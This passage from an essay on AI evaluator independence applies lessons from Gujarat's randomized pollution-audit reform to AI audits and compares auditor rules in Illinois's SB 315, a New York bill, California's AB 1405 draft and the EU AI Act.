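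| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also influence the average, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

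Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay mattered, but the researchers didn't introduce it at random. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with repeat checks. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If the fee is too low, an honest auditor can't afford to do the work.

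Gujarat's old rules already included professional qualifications, compulsory rotation and penalties for false reports, all of which people now recommend for AI auditors. Under those rules, auditors still wrongly passed 29% of readings.

### Few evaluators and few developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in several important ways, including the number of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of evaluators can assess a leading AI developer.

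Random assignment could still work with only a few evaluators. If a regulator drew one of four by lot each year, an evaluator could not improve its chance of being chosen again by writing a friendly report. But a developer could reasonably object to some evaluators, such as one that a rival partly owns, or one that has no biologists when the assessment covers biological risks. If the developer could reject three of the four, it would again be choosing its own auditor.

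A lottery can't stop evaluators from worrying about future jobs when there are so few AI developers. A Gujarat auditor who angered one factory could still work with hundreds of others, but an AI researcher who angers Anthropic loses one of a few possible employers at the top of the field. The researcher may hesitate to criticize Anthropic even if the company has no say in the evaluation. Waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs at companies they have assessed would help, but would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

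A regulator would have to recheck nearly every AI evaluation report to get an effect similar to the one in Gujarat. A Gujarat team could audit 15 plants a year, with three visits to each, so if 20% of visits were rechecked, it could expect about nine repeat checks a year. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that wrote two long reports a year would expect one every two and a half years.

Some AI findings would also be hard to check in this way. The Gujarat colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. A second evaluator could repeat a benchmark test in the same way. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace required judgement, and other reasonable methods gave quite different answers. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion on such questions might only teach them to guess what the other team would say. It would be more useful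 to have another team read the evidence that a developer had redacted and report whether it supported the published conclusion.

Central payment and assignment would probably also help less than they did in Gujarat, where auditors were inventing data. There is no sign that AI evaluators do so. The more plausible worries are that they soften their criticism or agree to too narrow a task. Central payment and assignment should reduce the temptation to soften criticism, but they would not widen the task unless whoever assigned the evaluators also chose what they examine.

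The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because an honest report could lead to penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. By contrast, an AI developer that receives a damning evaluation today faces bad publicity and perhaps difficult questions from its board.

### What Illinois will require

Only a law can make a developer admit an evaluator it did not choose. Bak-Coleman points out that embedded assessments borrow from nuclear safety, but the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants work for the federal regulator, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

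Illinois has gone further than other US states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first to require independent audits of the largest developers. The state's governor signed the law, known as SB 315, in July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. It applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 each must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

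- The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but payment can't depend on the results.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of advanced models.
- The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
- The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
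- The auditor's report must name everyone involved and list their conflicts of interest.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The right to documents improves on today's pilots, in which a developer can refuse any request. But Illinois's system for choosing auditors is roughly the one that failed in Gujarat. The company hires and pays the auditor, professional standards apply, and nobody repeats the work to check it. The ban on payment by results won't improve on Gujarat's old rules if developers and auditors both understand that a lenient report helps the auditor get hired again the next year.

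The act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned Anthropic shares would clearly be disqualified from auditing Anthropic, but a court might have to decide whether the same applies to one that got a third of its income from Anthropic's employees. The act also doesn't mention services other than auditing, so an auditor might be able to earn consulting fees from the developer it audits, as Andersen did from Enron.

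The developer redacts the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted version, and they can request access only on the same terms. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some by other means. But the act gives officials no clear right to check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or just hides something embarrassing to the developer.

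There may also be too few auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. If only two or three firms qualify by 2028, developers will have less room to shop around, but each auditor will depend heavily on each client.

### New York, California and the European Union

A New York bill contains a similar ban on financial ties but handles publication better. The auditor, which the bill calls a verifier, would publish a summary itself within 60 days of completing the report, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. These two changes would remove much of the control over publication that Illinois leaves to developers, although the developer would still hire the verifier.

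California has considered regulating the auditors themselves. A draft of AB 1405 (California Legislature, 2025) would have the state enrol AI auditors who carry out any AI audit that state law requires. Developers could still pick the most agreeable auditor on the list, but the list would also let a regulator draw names by lot, as Gujarat's certification did. In October 2026 lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

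The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority the most power. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The Act mentions access through an API (the interface that lets software send requests to a model) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on draft rules that specify what this access includes. The draft lists the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees.

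If the Commission keeps that wording, it will have a legal claim to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised evaluators but OpenAI's pilots did not provide. The Future of Life Institute argues that stating this access explicitly makes long court battles over what the Commission may see less likely. It also argues that testers who can only send requests to a model will miss some dangers.

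| | Illinois's act | New York bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who engages the evaluator | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in either direction | No financial stake in either direction | Experts must be independent of AI providers |
| What officials can see | The auditor's report, with redactions | The auditor's full report, on request | The model itself, with employee-level access under the draft rules |

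The EU's approach takes the choice of evaluator and control of access away from the developer. But the Commission's evaluations are optional, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year. The Commission would also draw on the same small group of experts as everyone else, and METR already advises its AI Office. For routine testing, the EU relies on a code of practice under which developers bring in outside evaluators and give them "appropriate" access, a term the code leaves vague.

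None of these laws combines the parts of the Gujarat system. A state could combine them by drawing auditors from an official register, paying them from a levy on developers, and asking a government institute to re-examine their work. It would still have to decide how to treat donors who own shares in AI companies, a problem Gujarat's auditors didn't have.

A legislature also sets an agenda when it decides what auditors must examine. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has a framework for catastrophic risks, follows it and describes it honestly. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer writes the framework and sets its thresholds. An auditor could therefore find OpenAI fully compliant without considering whether its thresholds were too high or how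 ChatGPT affects teenagers.
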